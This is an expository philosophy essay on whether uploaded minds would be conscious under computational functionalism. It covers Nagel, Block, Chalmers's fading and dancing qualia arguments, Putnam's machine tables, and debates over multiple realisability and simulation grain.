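# Computational functionalism and the claim that consciousness is too loosely defined to decide whether uploaded minds have experiences

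## The question about uploaded minds and the terms it uses

Computational functionalism is the position in the philosophy of mind that performing the right kind of computations is both necessary and sufficient for having a mind, including consciousness. This claim bears directly on mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mental life from a brain to a computer. Nobody can do this at present. In one imagined version, Maria, who has a fatal illness, agrees to be uploaded. Technicians freeze her brain, cut it into thin layers, and record where the neurons lie and how they connect. They load the record into a program that models the behaviour of neurons and link the program to an artificial body with cameras for eyes. When the artificial hand touches a hot stove, it jerks back, and a voice with Maria's turns of phrase says that it hurts.

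Does a program running an upload of Maria's mind feel pain? Computational functionalists say that if the program carries out the right computation, its pain is as real as Maria's was. Their opponents say that running a program is not enough, either because computation is the wrong kind of thing to amount to experience or because experience depends on the physical make-up of a brain. Others say that the question is too loosely posed to have an answer, because "consciousness" and related words do not have exact enough meanings to decide a case so unlike the ones in which people learned to use them.

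### Experience and access

In Maria's case, the question is about what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences. The standard wording comes from Nagel (1974), *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, which proposed that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism. People also call someone conscious when she is awake, paying attention, or able to report what is going on in her mind, but those are different senses of the word.

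Nagel chose bats because most people accept that bats have experiences, yet bats perceive the world mainly through sonar, which works like no human sense. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects by mouth, but this shows at most what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does. Nagel held that there are also facts about what it is like for the bat, even if humans can never form the concepts needed to grasp them.

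The English phrase "what it is like" can be misleading, and Nagel explains in a footnote that it means how things are for the subject, not what the experience resembles. Everyone in the debate can accept that Maria's upload resembles Maria, since it was designed to.

Experiences also differ in how they feel. Qualia are these felt qualities, such as the look of red, the look of green or the taste of coffee. Some writers use "qualia" and "phenomenal consciousness" to mean the same thing, but distinguishing them helps separate the question of whether Maria's upload has any experiences at all from the question of whether a burn feels to it the way burns felt to her.

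Phenomenal consciousness is easily confused with what Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, named access consciousness. A state is access-conscious if a representation of its content is ready for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block did not treat the speech condition as necessary, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. He offered no comparable definition of phenomenal consciousness. He admitted that he could not define it without circularity, and that people can only point to it with rough synonyms and examples such as seeing, smelling and being in pain.

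Two of Block's cases show how experience and access might occur separately. In the first, you are deep in conversation and realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's description, you experienced the noise all along, but it became available to your reasoning and speech only at noon. The second case starts from blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet when an experimenter makes them guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal, they guess reliably. Block imagines a patient who learns to prompt himself, so that the knowledge that there is an X on his blind side just comes to him, without any visual experience of the X. That patient would have access without experience. Block knew of no one like this and claimed only that the case is conceivable.

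Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, argue that Block mistook two necessary conditions for consciousness for two types of it. They propose that a state is conscious only if its content has a format that could be felt and other systems in the brain have access to it. A state that meets just one condition counts as unconscious processing. Phillips, in a 2026 reply, *In defense of a distinction*, objects that this settles by definition whether experience ever occurs without access, which researchers ought to investigate. Both sides agree that the two concepts differ, which is all the question about Maria requires. The dispute about her upload is over phenomenal consciousness, because if the upload works as described, information about the burn reaches whatever controls its planning and speech. It therefore has access consciousness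 or something very close to it, though someone who denies that a program can reason at all would contest even this.

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers drew a similar distinction between the problems of explaining consciousness. What he calls the easy problems include explaining how a system discriminates between stimuli, integrates information, reports its own states and controls its behaviour. They are easy only in a relative sense, and he expected the details to take a century or two of empirical work. But researchers know what a solution would look like. They would explain how people report their mental states, for example, by finding the mechanism that produces the reports. The hard problem is to explain why performing all these functions comes with experience. Chalmers contrasts it with the gene. Once biologists had shown how DNA stores and transmits hereditary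 information, it made no sense to ask why DNA was also a gene, because a gene is just something that does that job. In his view, it still makes sense to ask why a brain that performs all these functions should also feel anything. Illusionists, who hold that phenomenal consciousness as philosophers describe it only seems to exist, think the hard problem rests on an error.

### Physicalism, functionalism and simulation

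Physicalism is the view that everything concrete, minds included, is physical or depends wholly on the physical. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what different theorists take consciousness to depend on, states this dependence as the rule that a system's mental state cannot change unless its physical state does. Physicalists mean "cannot" in the strongest sense, that no possible world is physically identical to ours but mentally different.

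Neither accepting nor rejecting physicalism settles whether uploads are conscious. A physicalist may think that pain is a kind of activity in living nerve tissue, in which case Maria's upload feels no pain, or that circuits could do whatever that tissue does that matters for pain. Chalmers rejects physicalism and takes experience to be a further, nonphysical property of the world, but still thinks that a good enough upload would be conscious.

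Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is. This role consists of what causes the state, what behaviour it leads to, and how it interacts with other states. On a simple version, pain is the state that bodily damage typically causes and that in turn causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. The material does not matter, just as a titanium pump can do the work of a heart. Computational functionalists add that these roles are computational, an idea Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s using the instruction tables of idealised computing machines. A functionalist can reject this addition. Chandaria and colleagues give the example of a biological functionalist who thinks that the role of pain includes acting on hormones and triggering survival instincts, which is more than processing data.

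To simulate a system is to run a program whose states stand for the states of that system and change in step with them. An upload is a simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to reproduce how that brain works. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes the ideal case. Each neuron, and any other part of the brain that makes a difference, has a corresponding computational element that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The elements connect as the neurons did, so a signal from an artificial eye passes through counterparts of the optic nerve and then the visual areas, and ends in an action like the one the original brain would have produced. Chalmers calls such a system a functional isomorph of the brain. How much detail it needs depends on whether it has to match the brain in overall behaviour, algorithms, neurons or molecules. This is the question of grain,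 and much of the disagreement about uploads is about it.

Such a system may be impossible. If a neuron's behaviour followed no computable rule, no program could duplicate it. Chalmers assumes that neurons do follow computable rules and asks what that would imply. Chandaria and colleagues give three conditions that must hold before a computer could have a mind in this way. The relevant workings of the brain must be computable in principle, people must be able to build a machine that can run the computation, and the simulation must preserve whatever organisation the mind depends on. They regard it as an open empirical question whether the brain is computable at all. Most of the philosophical dispute assumes that engineers have built such a system and that it runs.

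Only some properties of an object carry over to a simulation of it. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, as Chalmers notes, but a simulated computer is a computer. The parties accept both examples but disagree about whether pain carries over, as computing does, or is lost, as wetness is.

### Ambiguous, vague and indeterminate words

Some people think that Maria's upload either feels pain or does not, even if we can never find out which, just as Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he died, though nobody knows what it was. We have no "consciousness meter", in Chalmers's phrase, to point at the machine, and perhaps we never will. Others say the question is too loosely posed. They think the problem lies in its words rather than in our ignorance, and words can be defective in different ways.

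A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings. "Is she at the bank?" may be about a riverbank or a financial institution, and the right answer may be yes for one and no for the other. Ambiguity does little harm as long as speakers notice it, but Block describes a case in which they did not. The Florentine Experimenters of the seventeenth century used a single expression, roughly "degree of heat", for what physicists now separate into temperature and heat. When they tested whether a source could melt paraffin, source A came out hotter than source B. When they measured how much ice each source melted in a given time, B came out hotter than A. With separate words for the two quantities, the paradox disappears and each question has a clear answer. Block thinks "consciousness" is ambiguous in much the same way, and Chalmers also calls the term ambiguous.

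"Bald" is vague because it has borderline cases, even though it has only one meaning. A man with no hair is bald and a man with a thick crop is not, but it seems wrong to say either of some men in between, and counting their hairs does not help. Vague words also give rise to slippery-slope puzzles, which philosophers call sorites arguments. For example, if plucking one hair never makes a man bald, it seems that no amount of plucking will. Chalmers discusses a puzzle of this form about personal identity, in which surgeons replace one per cent of Dave's brain with equivalent silicon circuits each month for a hundred months. It seems that no single operation could turn him into someone else, so the wholly artificial system at the end should still be Dave. Chalmers observes that one way to resist this conclusion is to hold that being the same person comes in degrees or has indeterminate cases.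 Someone who held the corresponding view of "conscious" could treat Maria's upload as a borderline case, like the man with thinning hair.

The word "caloric" raises a different difficulty. Chemists in the late eighteenth century used it for a weightless fluid that they thought flowed from hot bodies into cold ones. Later physicists found no such fluid and explained heating by the energy of moving particles. Either caloric does not exist, because being a fluid was part of what the word meant, or caloric is that energy and the chemists were wrong about its nature. The chemists' usage may not settle which is right, because as long as everyone believed in the fluid, nobody had a reason to separate the word's meaning from the theory. This is semantic indeterminacy, in which the past use of a word leaves open what it refers to or requires. It differs from the ambiguity of "bank", which has two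 established meanings, and from vagueness, which involves borderline cases. The philosophers Brown and Papineau use the example of caloric in an argument about consciousness.

These faults call for different treatment. If "Is the upload conscious?" is ambiguous, separating the meanings turns it into several questions, each of which may have a good answer. If "conscious" is vague, there can still be clear cases on both sides, and an upload may be one of them. But if nothing in the way people have used "conscious" settles whether a conscious being must have, say, a living brain, then even a complete science of brains and computers would not answer the question about Maria, and people would have to decide how to go on using the word.

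### What is at stake for someone deciding whether to upload

Maria probably won't see this as a question of how words are used. Before she signs, she wants to know what Chalmers asks about his own case, "will I survive?" He splits this into whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person. If the upload can't have experiences, then arguably Maria no longer exists. If she does exist in some sense, she is at best what philosophers call a zombie, a being that functions like a conscious one but has no experiences, and her existence has much less meaning and value. So Maria cannot survive consciously as an upload if biological theories of consciousness are correct. If functionalist theories are correct, uploads almost certainly can be conscious, which removes one obstacle to her survival.

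The question of identity would remain even then. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has experiences of exactly the same kind, but if someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. Maria's upload might likewise have the same kind of experiences as Maria without being her. Because the scan destroyed her brain, she survived if the upload is her and died if it is only a copy. Philosophers disagree about such questions. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that asked about a related case, a teletransporter that rebuilds a person out of new matter. In that survey, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards calling it survival, and 31 per cent death. Chalmers himself is inclined to be optimistic about destructive uploading but says he would hesitate before going through with it.

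He also mentions the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one. Whether it is still the same ship seems to be in some sense a verbal question, which people could settle by stipulation, but it is natural to think that a person's survival is more than a verbal question. Anyone who holds that there is no answer to whether an upload is conscious has to tell Maria that part of what she wants to know is more like the question about the ship.

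Some people already face a version of her decision. Chalmers points out that anyone with enough money or suitable insurance can arrange for cryonic preservation, in which a company keeps the brain or the whole body at low temperature after death. They can leave instructions for what should happen to the brain as technology develops, and which instructions make sense depends on whether they think an upload would have experiences and would be them.

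## What computational functionalism claims and why many accept it

In the early 1960s, philosophers who thought minds were physical had two main accounts of pain. Behaviourists took it to be a tendency to wince, complain and pull away, while identity theorists took it to be a type of brain state, just as lightning is a type of electrical discharge. Hilary Putnam later proposed that pain is a state of a computing machine, and that any animal able to feel pain is such a machine.

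Putnam arrived at computational functionalism in stages, which Piccinini reconstructs in *The Mind as Neural Software?*. In 1960, Putnam compared mental states to the states of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of rules as it reads and writes symbols on a tape. He noticed that a machine state is defined by how it affects and responds to inputs, outputs and other states, and the same seemed true of mental states. He did not yet conclude that people are Turing machines, and in a 1967 paper he still allowed that the mind might be something "quite different and more complicated". In another paper that year, *Psychological Predicates*, he dropped this reservation and said that mental states are states of a probabilistic machine, whose table gives the chance of each next state instead of fixing it.

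### A drinks machine with two states

Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, illustrates the idea with a vending machine that accepts nickels and dimes, sells Coke and has two internal states. Let a drink cost ten cents, and call the states A and B. This is the whole machine table:

| Coin | Machine in state A | Machine in state B |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing, goes into B | Gives a drink, goes into A |
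| Dime | Gives a drink, stays in A | Gives a drink and a nickel, goes into A |

Each cell is a conditional. For example, if the machine is in A and receives a nickel, it gives nothing and goes into B. Two nickels take the machine from A to B and back to A, and the customer gets a drink after the second. A customer who puts in a nickel and then a dime gets a drink and five cents in change.

State B is defined by its place in the machine's table, and saying that the machine remembers a nickel or wants another one adds nothing. Block himself gives a crude picture of the theory by treating one state as a desire for the full price and the other as a desire for half of it, though he adds that no functionalist thinks a Coke machine desires anything. A full definition needs only two placeholders, P and Q, for states that meet these conditions: in P, a nickel produces nothing and moves the machine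 to Q, while a dime produces a drink and leaves it in P; in Q, a nickel produces a drink, a dime produces a drink and a nickel, and either coin moves the machine to P. The machine is in A when it is in the state that fills P's place, and in B when it is in the state that fills Q's. Nobody can define either state without mentioning the other, and the definition assumes only coins, drinks and a little logic.

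It also doesn't specify what the machine is made of. State A could be the position of a lever or a charge in a circuit. Block (1996), in an encyclopedia article also called *What is Functionalism?*, points out that even an immaterial soul could operate such a machine if it followed the table. Functionalism is an account of what all pains have in common, so it does not by itself rule out souls.

To apply the method to minds, a functionalist replaces the table with a psychological theory. Block uses a deliberately silly one, in which pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Putting variables in place of the mental words gives this definition:

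*y* is in pain if and only if there are states *x*₁ and *x*₂ such that pin pricks cause *x*₁, *x*₁ causes both *x*₂ and loud noises, *x*₂ causes brow wrinkling, and *y* has *x*₁.

The words "pain" and "worry" no longer appear. Behaviourists also wanted to define mental states in non-mental words, but they tried to define each state separately. Someone who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if she believes it is ice cream and isn't trying to lose weight, so a definition of her desire has to mention her beliefs and her other desires. Functionalists define all of these states together. They can also say that pain causes wincing, whereas for a behaviourist such as Gilbert Ryle, being in pain just meant being disposed to wince in certain circumstances.

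Machine tables turned out to be too simple for human psychology. The vending machine is in exactly one state at a time, but a person can have a headache, hope for rain and believe that Paris is in France at once. A table also couldn't list all the beliefs a person could have, because, as Block notes, there is arguably no limit to them. Later functionalists kept Putnam's idea that a mental state is defined by its relations, but they spoke more generally of computational states, or of causal roles with no mention of computers.

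### Functionalism without computation

Putnam's proposal combines two claims that philosophers often run together. Piccinini separates them:

- Functionalism: the mind is the functional organisation of the brain, or of any system organised in the same way.
- Computationalism: the functional organisation of the brain is computational.
- Computational functionalism: both of these are true, so the mind is the computational organisation of the brain.

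Functionalism does not entail computationalism, because many organised systems do not compute. An engineer can explain how an engine produces power by listing its parts, what each one does (the camshaft lifts the valves) and how they fit together, without mentioning computation. On Piccinini's account, a system computes if its function is to turn strings of digits into other strings according to a general rule. A digit is a state that belongs to one of a finite number of types, and the process depends on its type and its position in the string. Stomachs do not compute in this sense, because even if someone sorted mouthfuls of food into a few types, such as protein and fat, digestion would not depend precisely on their order of arrival.

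Computationalism does not entail functionalism. Even if the brain works by computing, how pain feels could depend on something else about the brain, such as what it is made of.

Different evidence bears on each claim. Whether the brain computes is an empirical question about the brain, so Piccinini thinks only neuroscience can settle it. He criticises computationalists for arguing that neuroscience is irrelevant because the same software can run on different hardware. They tried to write programs that do what people do, but a program that plays chess as well as a person doesn't show that the person's brain runs a program. Thought experiments don't show how neurons work either, but they do bear on functionalism, which is a claim about what makes something a mental state. Creatures that share our mental states but have different bodies are also evidence relevant to functionalism.

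Computational functionalism is false if either claim is false, but functionalism could still be true. Piccinini says Paul Churchland overlooked this in a 2005 paper, which argued that functionalism is false because the brain is a network unlike a Turing machine. Similarly, a thought experiment in which the right program runs without any experience would show at most that computation is not enough for experience, and some other kind of functional organisation might still be enough.

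The slogan that the mind is the software of the brain can be read as a weaker or stronger claim. In the weakest version, the brain merely fits some computational description. This doesn't distinguish minds from galaxies, which cosmologists also describe with computational rules. Putnam may have accepted his theory partly in this weak sense, because he held that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. Taken literally, the slogan means that the brain stores and executes programs, as a laptop does. This would explain why people can keep acquiring new skills. Computers can do this by loading new programs, and almost nothing else can. It would also mean that a computer holding Maria's program might have a mind while switched off, in the same sense that a person in dreamless sleep has one. Piccinini also allows for a general version between these two, in which the brain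 really does compute but perhaps without stored programs, as many artificial neural networks do.

### How closely a program must match the brain

If two people stub their toes and one says "damn" and the other "darn", their pains have had different effects. If that made the pains different mental states, the desires and beliefs connected with them would differ too, and the two people would have almost no mental states in common. Block and Jerry Fodor raised this as a problem for functionalists, who have to specify a grain, that is, which differences matter.

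Matching only inputs and outputs is a very coarse way to compare computations. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two ways of sorting a list. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order, while merge sort splits the list, sorts the pieces and combines them. Both produce the same sorted list from any starting list, so they compute the same function by different algorithms. A computational functionalist might hold that consciousness depends only on the function, or that it depends on the algorithm as well. Someone who thinks it depends on the physical parts that carry out the algorithm, in a way no algorithm captures, rejects computational functionalism.

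If only the function mattered, a vast lookup table that listed Maria's response to every possible history of stimuli would have Maria's mind. Schwitzgebel, in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, thinks such a table is probably too different from us inside. He suggests that a system would be similar enough if it divided scenes into objects, stored long-term memories, combined words using a grammar, and monitored its own body and goals, or did the abstract causal equivalent of these things. The details could differ from ours.

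In *Two flavors of computational functionalism*, McLean draws the distinction in level of detail that matters most for uploads. Theoretical computational functionalism, as he calls it, is the claim that a perfect simulation of a brain, accurate down to its atoms, would have the same experiences as the brain. Practical computational functionalism is the claim that a much coarser simulation, running on an ordinary computer at the speed of a real brain, would have them too. The practical claim is stronger because it implies that a modeller can leave out most of the molecular detail, keep something like the pattern of neurons firing, and lose nothing that matters to experience. McLean traces its appeal to the success of models that treat the brain as hardware and the mind as a program simple enough for firing neurons to encode, perhaps with some help from other cells.

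Anyone who accepts the practical claim has good reason to accept the theoretical one, because a perfect simulation would also reproduce the firing pattern. But someone who thinks that chemicals diffusing between cells affect experience could accept the theoretical claim and reject the practical one, expecting the atomic simulation to be conscious but not the neuron-level program. The theoretical claim would be of little use to Maria, because her technicians recorded only the positions and connections of her neurons. Acting on it would require methods for simulating enormous numbers of interacting quantum particles. McLean's *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* reports that his confidence in computational functionalism has fallen from about 80 to about 30 per cent.

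### The argument from octopus pain

Putnam's best-known argument against the identity theory relied on the variety of animals that feel pain. He was sure that octopuses do, and an octopus has a nervous system very unlike ours, with most of its neurons in its arms. The argument from multiple realisability, the possibility that the same mental state occurs in systems made of different materials, goes roughly like this:

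1. Humans and octopuses can both be in pain.
2. The physical state that underlies pain in humans is of a different kind from the one that underlies it in octopuses.
3. If pain were a kind of physical state, every creature in pain would be in a physical state of that kind.
4. So pain is not a kind of physical state.
5. The best account of what humans and octopuses in pain have in common is that each is in a state with a certain causal role.
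6. So to be in pain is to be in a state with that role.

David Lewis accepted that pains share a role but thought "pain" could still name a brain state in us and a different state in other creatures, as "the winning number" names 17 in one lottery and 596 in another. Block replies that the shared role can still be what makes both states pains, as functionalists claim. The states need not share a physical property that makes them pains, just as 17 and 596 share no numerical property that makes them winners.

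Other critics dispute the second premise. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), argued that philosophers compare mental states in less detail than brain states. Human and octopus hunger look alike only if we ignore how differently the two animals seek food, and if we ignore as much detail about their brains, the physical states may look alike too. They added that neuroscientists routinely match brain areas across species, partly by what the areas do, and use animal studies to learn about human brains. This would make little sense if each species had its own physical basis for the same mental function. But most of that research is on mammals, which inherited similar brains from a common ancestor, so it is weaker evidence about octopuses.

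Lawrence Shapiro objected in 2000 that a physical difference matters only if it changes how the job gets done. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull corks in the same way, so they are not two realisations in any interesting sense, whereas corkscrews with different mechanisms may be. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro apply a stricter version of this test to minds and find much less multiple realisation than philosophers had assumed. A functionalist might accept the corkscrew example, since the difference between silicon and neurons may be like that between aluminium and steel. The critics can answer that pulling corks depends on stiffness, a physical property both metals have, and that nobody yet knows what neurons and chips would have to share.

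In a 2022 paper, Rosa Cao questions whether functionalism supports multiple realisability. Besides firing, neurons take part in many chemical exchanges with the tissue around them. If all of this belongs to their functional role, perhaps only something very like a neuron could fill it. A functionalist who agreed with her would have to conclude that electronic uploads cannot work.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument does not show that Maria's upload could feel pain. Octopuses and humans are both living animals with neurons, so their both feeling pain does not show that something without neurons could. Nor does it show that the role of pain is computational. Chalmers tries to show that silicon could support experience as neurons do with a different thought experiment, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons with chips one at a time. Still, the argument from multiple realisability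 did much to persuade philosophers to accept functionalism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely accepted theory of mental states.

### The argument from computable physics

Another argument for conscious uploads starts from the physics of the brain:

1. The physical processes in a human brain follow laws whose consequences a computer can calculate as accurately as one likes.
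2. So a powerful enough computer could simulate a human brain, atom by atom if necessary.
3. A simulation as accurate as that would reproduce whatever makes the brain conscious.
4. So a powerful enough computer could be conscious.

The Church–Turing thesis does not establish the first premise, although people sometimes cite it in support. The thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything a mathematician could compute by following a step-by-step method, and it does not follow that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process. Piccinini finds this mistake in a 1951 paper by John von Neumann, who thought Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved that a network of their model neurons could produce anything that someone can describe completely and unambiguously. They had not proved this, and the neurons in their 1943 model were highly simplified. Support for the first premise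 has to come from physics and neuroscience. Physicists approximate the behaviour of many systems numerically, which is some reason to think the same can be done for brains, but not a proof.

The more serious difficulty is the step from the second line to the third, from what a computer can simulate to what it reproduces. If the first two lines are true of brains, they are presumably true of stomachs, yet a perfect simulation of a stomach digests no food. The argument therefore needs the extra premise that consciousness, unlike digestion, depends only on the kind of organisation that an accurate simulation shares with the original. This premise is very close to computational functionalism itself. The argument can therefore help people who already accept the view work out what it implies about brain simulations, but it gives those who doubt it no independent reason to change their minds.

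Chalmers argues that mental properties depend only on a system's abstract causal organisation, the pattern of interaction among its parts (whatever they are made of), described finely enough to determine the system's behaviour. Piccinini replies that a description that fine would also capture the causal side of digestion and combustion, so minds would have no special connection with computation. He adds that if the description leaves out enough to exclude digestion, we have no reason to think it includes everything about minds. The first objection is too quick, because a simulated stomach could share the whole causal pattern and still break down no food. But pain, like digestion, might require something beyond the pattern.

 

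Some functionalists think it matters whether a mind's functions are actually carried out or only simulated. Schwitzgebel uses the name "bare functionalism" for functionalism with no commitment to computation. John Searle, a leading critic of the computer model of the mind, often pointed out that a computer model of an oven cooks no turkey, and a bare functionalist can agree that this matters. A substance is a poison only if it tends to sicken those who swallow it, and perhaps a state is pain only if it tends to produce actual screaming, protest and avoidance. On this view, there is a stronger case that Maria's upload feels pain, because its artificial hand actually jerks back from the stove, than that an upload living in a simulated kitchen does. Computational functionalists hold instead that if the two uploads perform the same computations, they have the same experiences. Digital computational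 functionalists add that the relevant computations are digital, carried out in discrete steps on discrete symbols, and not analog, which would involve continuously varying quantities.

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) rejects the third line for a more radical reason. It argues that symbolic computation is a description rather than a physical process in its own right, and that this description depends on an experiencing being to divide continuous physical changes into a finite set of meaningful states. If so, computation cannot produce experience, because it requires someone who already has experiences.

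### A working assumption in research on AI

Researchers who want to assess AI systems for consciousness cannot wait for philosophers to settle these questions. In work published in 2023 and 2025, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues looked for signs of consciousness in how AI systems process information. Chandaria and colleagues note that these efforts are explicitly conditional on theses such as computational functionalism. The assumption is useful because, if the right computation is enough for consciousness, researchers can find out whether an AI system is conscious by studying what it computes. If consciousness requires living tissue, an AI system could have every computational feature of a conscious brain and still not be conscious.

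The choice of assumption can matter as much as the evidence. Chandaria and colleagues built a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with degrees of confidence in different grains. Its estimates of the probability that current language models have a capacity for consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and which grains one thinks matter. They use these figures to illustrate how sensitive the result is to assumptions, and warn against treating them as an established range.

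Someone can reject computational functionalism and still think that computers can be conscious. If the right computation is sufficient for consciousness but not necessary, the view is false, but Maria's upload is still conscious, and some things that do not compute may be too. Campero and colleagues point out that even if the right computation is not sufficient, a digital system might be conscious because its hardware meets some further, non-computational condition. The same upload might then feel pain on one machine and nothing on another.

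Computational functionalism doesn't imply that ordinary digital computers can be conscious either. A computational functionalist may think that the brain's computations are essentially analog and that a digital machine can only imitate them. She would advise Maria against a digital upload but might not object to an analog one.

Someone who gives up the view about experience can still keep computational explanations of memory, language and planning. Piccinini argues that the thought experiments show at most that computation fails to explain some aspects of the mind. McLean's *Computational functionalism on trial* likens the view to Newtonian mechanics, which is strictly false but still very useful for making sense of things.

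## The argument from replacing neurons one at a time

The argument from octopus pain does not show that silicon could support experience as neurons do. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) tried to give a reason to think it could by asking what would happen to a person's experience while surgeons replaced their neurons with chips.

Chalmers concludes that if a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same kind. This is the principle of organisational invariance. A system's functional organisation is described by its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state and the system's outputs depend on earlier states and inputs. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain. Two systems are functional isomorphs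 only if they share this organisation and are in corresponding states at the time, because a sleeping twin does not share the experiences of a waking one.

### Fading qualia

Dave is at a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms in front of him, a roaring crowd and a throbbing headache. Robot is a functional isomorph of Dave with silicon chips for neurons. Chalmers supposes, for the sake of argument, that Robot has no experiences, and then looks for trouble:

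1. Surgeons replace one of Dave's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal as the neuron would. They go on to its neighbours, and eventually to every neuron, which leaves a copy of Robot.
2. Dave's functional organisation stays the same throughout, so his behaviour does too. So do his judgements, if what someone judges depends on how his brain functions.
3. Dave has vivid experiences and Robot has none, so experience either vanishes suddenly along the way or fades over many replacements.
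4. If it vanishes suddenly, the loss of a single neuron wipes out a whole field of vivid experience, which is very implausible.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series is conscious and rational but badly wrong about his own experiences, which is also implausible.
6. So the supposition is probably false, and Robot is conscious.

If consciousness disappeared suddenly, that would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any that physicists know of, and the break would have to come at an arbitrary point, such as the replacement of the last neuron before the halfway mark. The surgeons could also replace that neuron a few molecules at a time, and then replacing just a few molecules would end consciousness.

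Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, defend sudden disappearance by pointing out that gradual causes can have abrupt effects. In their example, the vividness of experience, *H*, changes at the rate *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵, where *L* rises and falls with the number of active neurons. When *L* is 0, vividness can settle at 1. As *L* falls to −0.25, that resting value falls slowly to about 0.71. If *L* falls further, the only resting value is 0, and experience collapses. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, objects that they give no positive reason to think vividness obeys an equation like this. Even if it did, *H* would fall through every value between 0.71 and 0, so there would still be faded experience, though perhaps only briefly.

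Chalmers calls the person in the middle of the series Joe. Dave sees bright red, while Joe perhaps sees a tepid pink. The crowd is a distant rumble to him and the headache is a mild twinge. Yet Joe talks about the dazzling uniforms and complains about the noise, because he is still a functional isomorph of Dave. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their functioning changes with it, and a drowsy person does not insist that she is wide awake.

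Some versions of the argument are weaker than Chalmers's. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it as an induction: replacing one neuron with a chip makes a negligible difference to consciousness, so replacing the next does too, and so on up to the last. The same reasoning would show that plucking out a man's hairs one at a time never makes him bald. Chalmers allows that experience might fade gradually, and objects only to what Joe would be like if it did.

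In 1992, John Searle described a different Joe, who finds that he is going blind as the chips go in. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. This Joe knows exactly what is happening to him, and Chalmers replies that nothing in his brain could hold that knowledge. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did when Dave was enjoying the game, and Searle presumably does not think the chips are producing the panic, so Joe's horror would have to occur without any corresponding activity in his brain.

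### Dancing qualia

If Robot is conscious, it might still see blue where Dave sees red. Fading qualia is no help here, because a gradual shift from red to blue need not leave anyone with faint experiences that he takes for vivid ones. Chalmers therefore has a second argument:

1. Suppose that Dave is having a red experience and his silicon isomorph a blue one.
2. Consider the stages at which chips have replaced 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to the difference between red and blue, so two neighbouring stages must differ enough for a person to notice if he had both experiences.
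3. Take someone at the earlier of these stages. Beside the neural circuit that the next stage would replace, surgeons install an equivalent silicon circuit, and a switch that decides which of the two affects the rest of his brain.
4. When they flip the switch, his experience changes noticeably, say from red to blue, because he is now just like the person at the later stage except for an idle circuit.
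5. The rest of his brain works exactly as it would have done without the flip, so he notices nothing. The surgeons can flip the switch back and forth, and the colours will dance before his eyes while he calmly goes on looking at an apple.
6. It is extremely implausible that a rational person who is paying attention could miss this. So the supposition is probably false, and the isomorph sees red.

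The same set-up also works against the idea that Robot has no experiences. In this case, the switch changes Dave's experiences from vivid to tepid and back. In 1995 Chalmers thought the switching argument was more powerful than the fading qualia argument, but according to Mogensen he had come to prefer fading qualia by 2010.

He also points out that the molecules in a living brain change all the time while its functions stay the same. If experience depended on such details, our own qualia might be dancing now, and the fact that we have noticed nothing would not be evidence against it. A biological theorist can fairly reply that a neuron with new molecules is still a living neuron. Her theory may give her a reason to care about the difference between a living neuron and an artificial replacement, but not about smaller differences.

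The argument leaves some gaps. A person could fail to notice a shift between two neighbouring shades of red or a change at the unattended edge of the visual field. The surgeons also cannot splice in a circuit that runs much faster or slower than the rest of the brain, so perhaps a change of speed could alter qualia. Chalmers grants all this but thinks it would be odd if there were such small exceptions and no large ones.

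Performing the operation would not help either. Chalmers says he would report a constant red and become even more convinced of his view, but both sides expect him to say that, since his functional organisation would be the same whichever side is right.

### From chips to a digital computer

Chalmers argues that denying organisational invariance has more implausible consequences than people expected, but he does not claim to have proved the principle. If it is true, it is a law of nature and not a truth of logic. The story of Joe contains no contradiction, and neither does a story about a world where Einstein's theory of relativity is false. The arguments also start from the fact that some brains are conscious, which we learn from experience. So in a universe with our laws, Robot's organisation might guarantee that it has experiences without being what those experiences consist in. Chalmers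 calls this nonreductive functionalism, and a dualist can accept it.

The argument's conclusion differs from computational functionalism in two other ways. It makes a certain organisation sufficient for a kind of experience but not necessary, so a creature organised quite differently might have the same experience. It also does not require the organisation to be computational. If neurons did something that no program could compute, an artificial part that did the same thing by other means would still preserve the experience.

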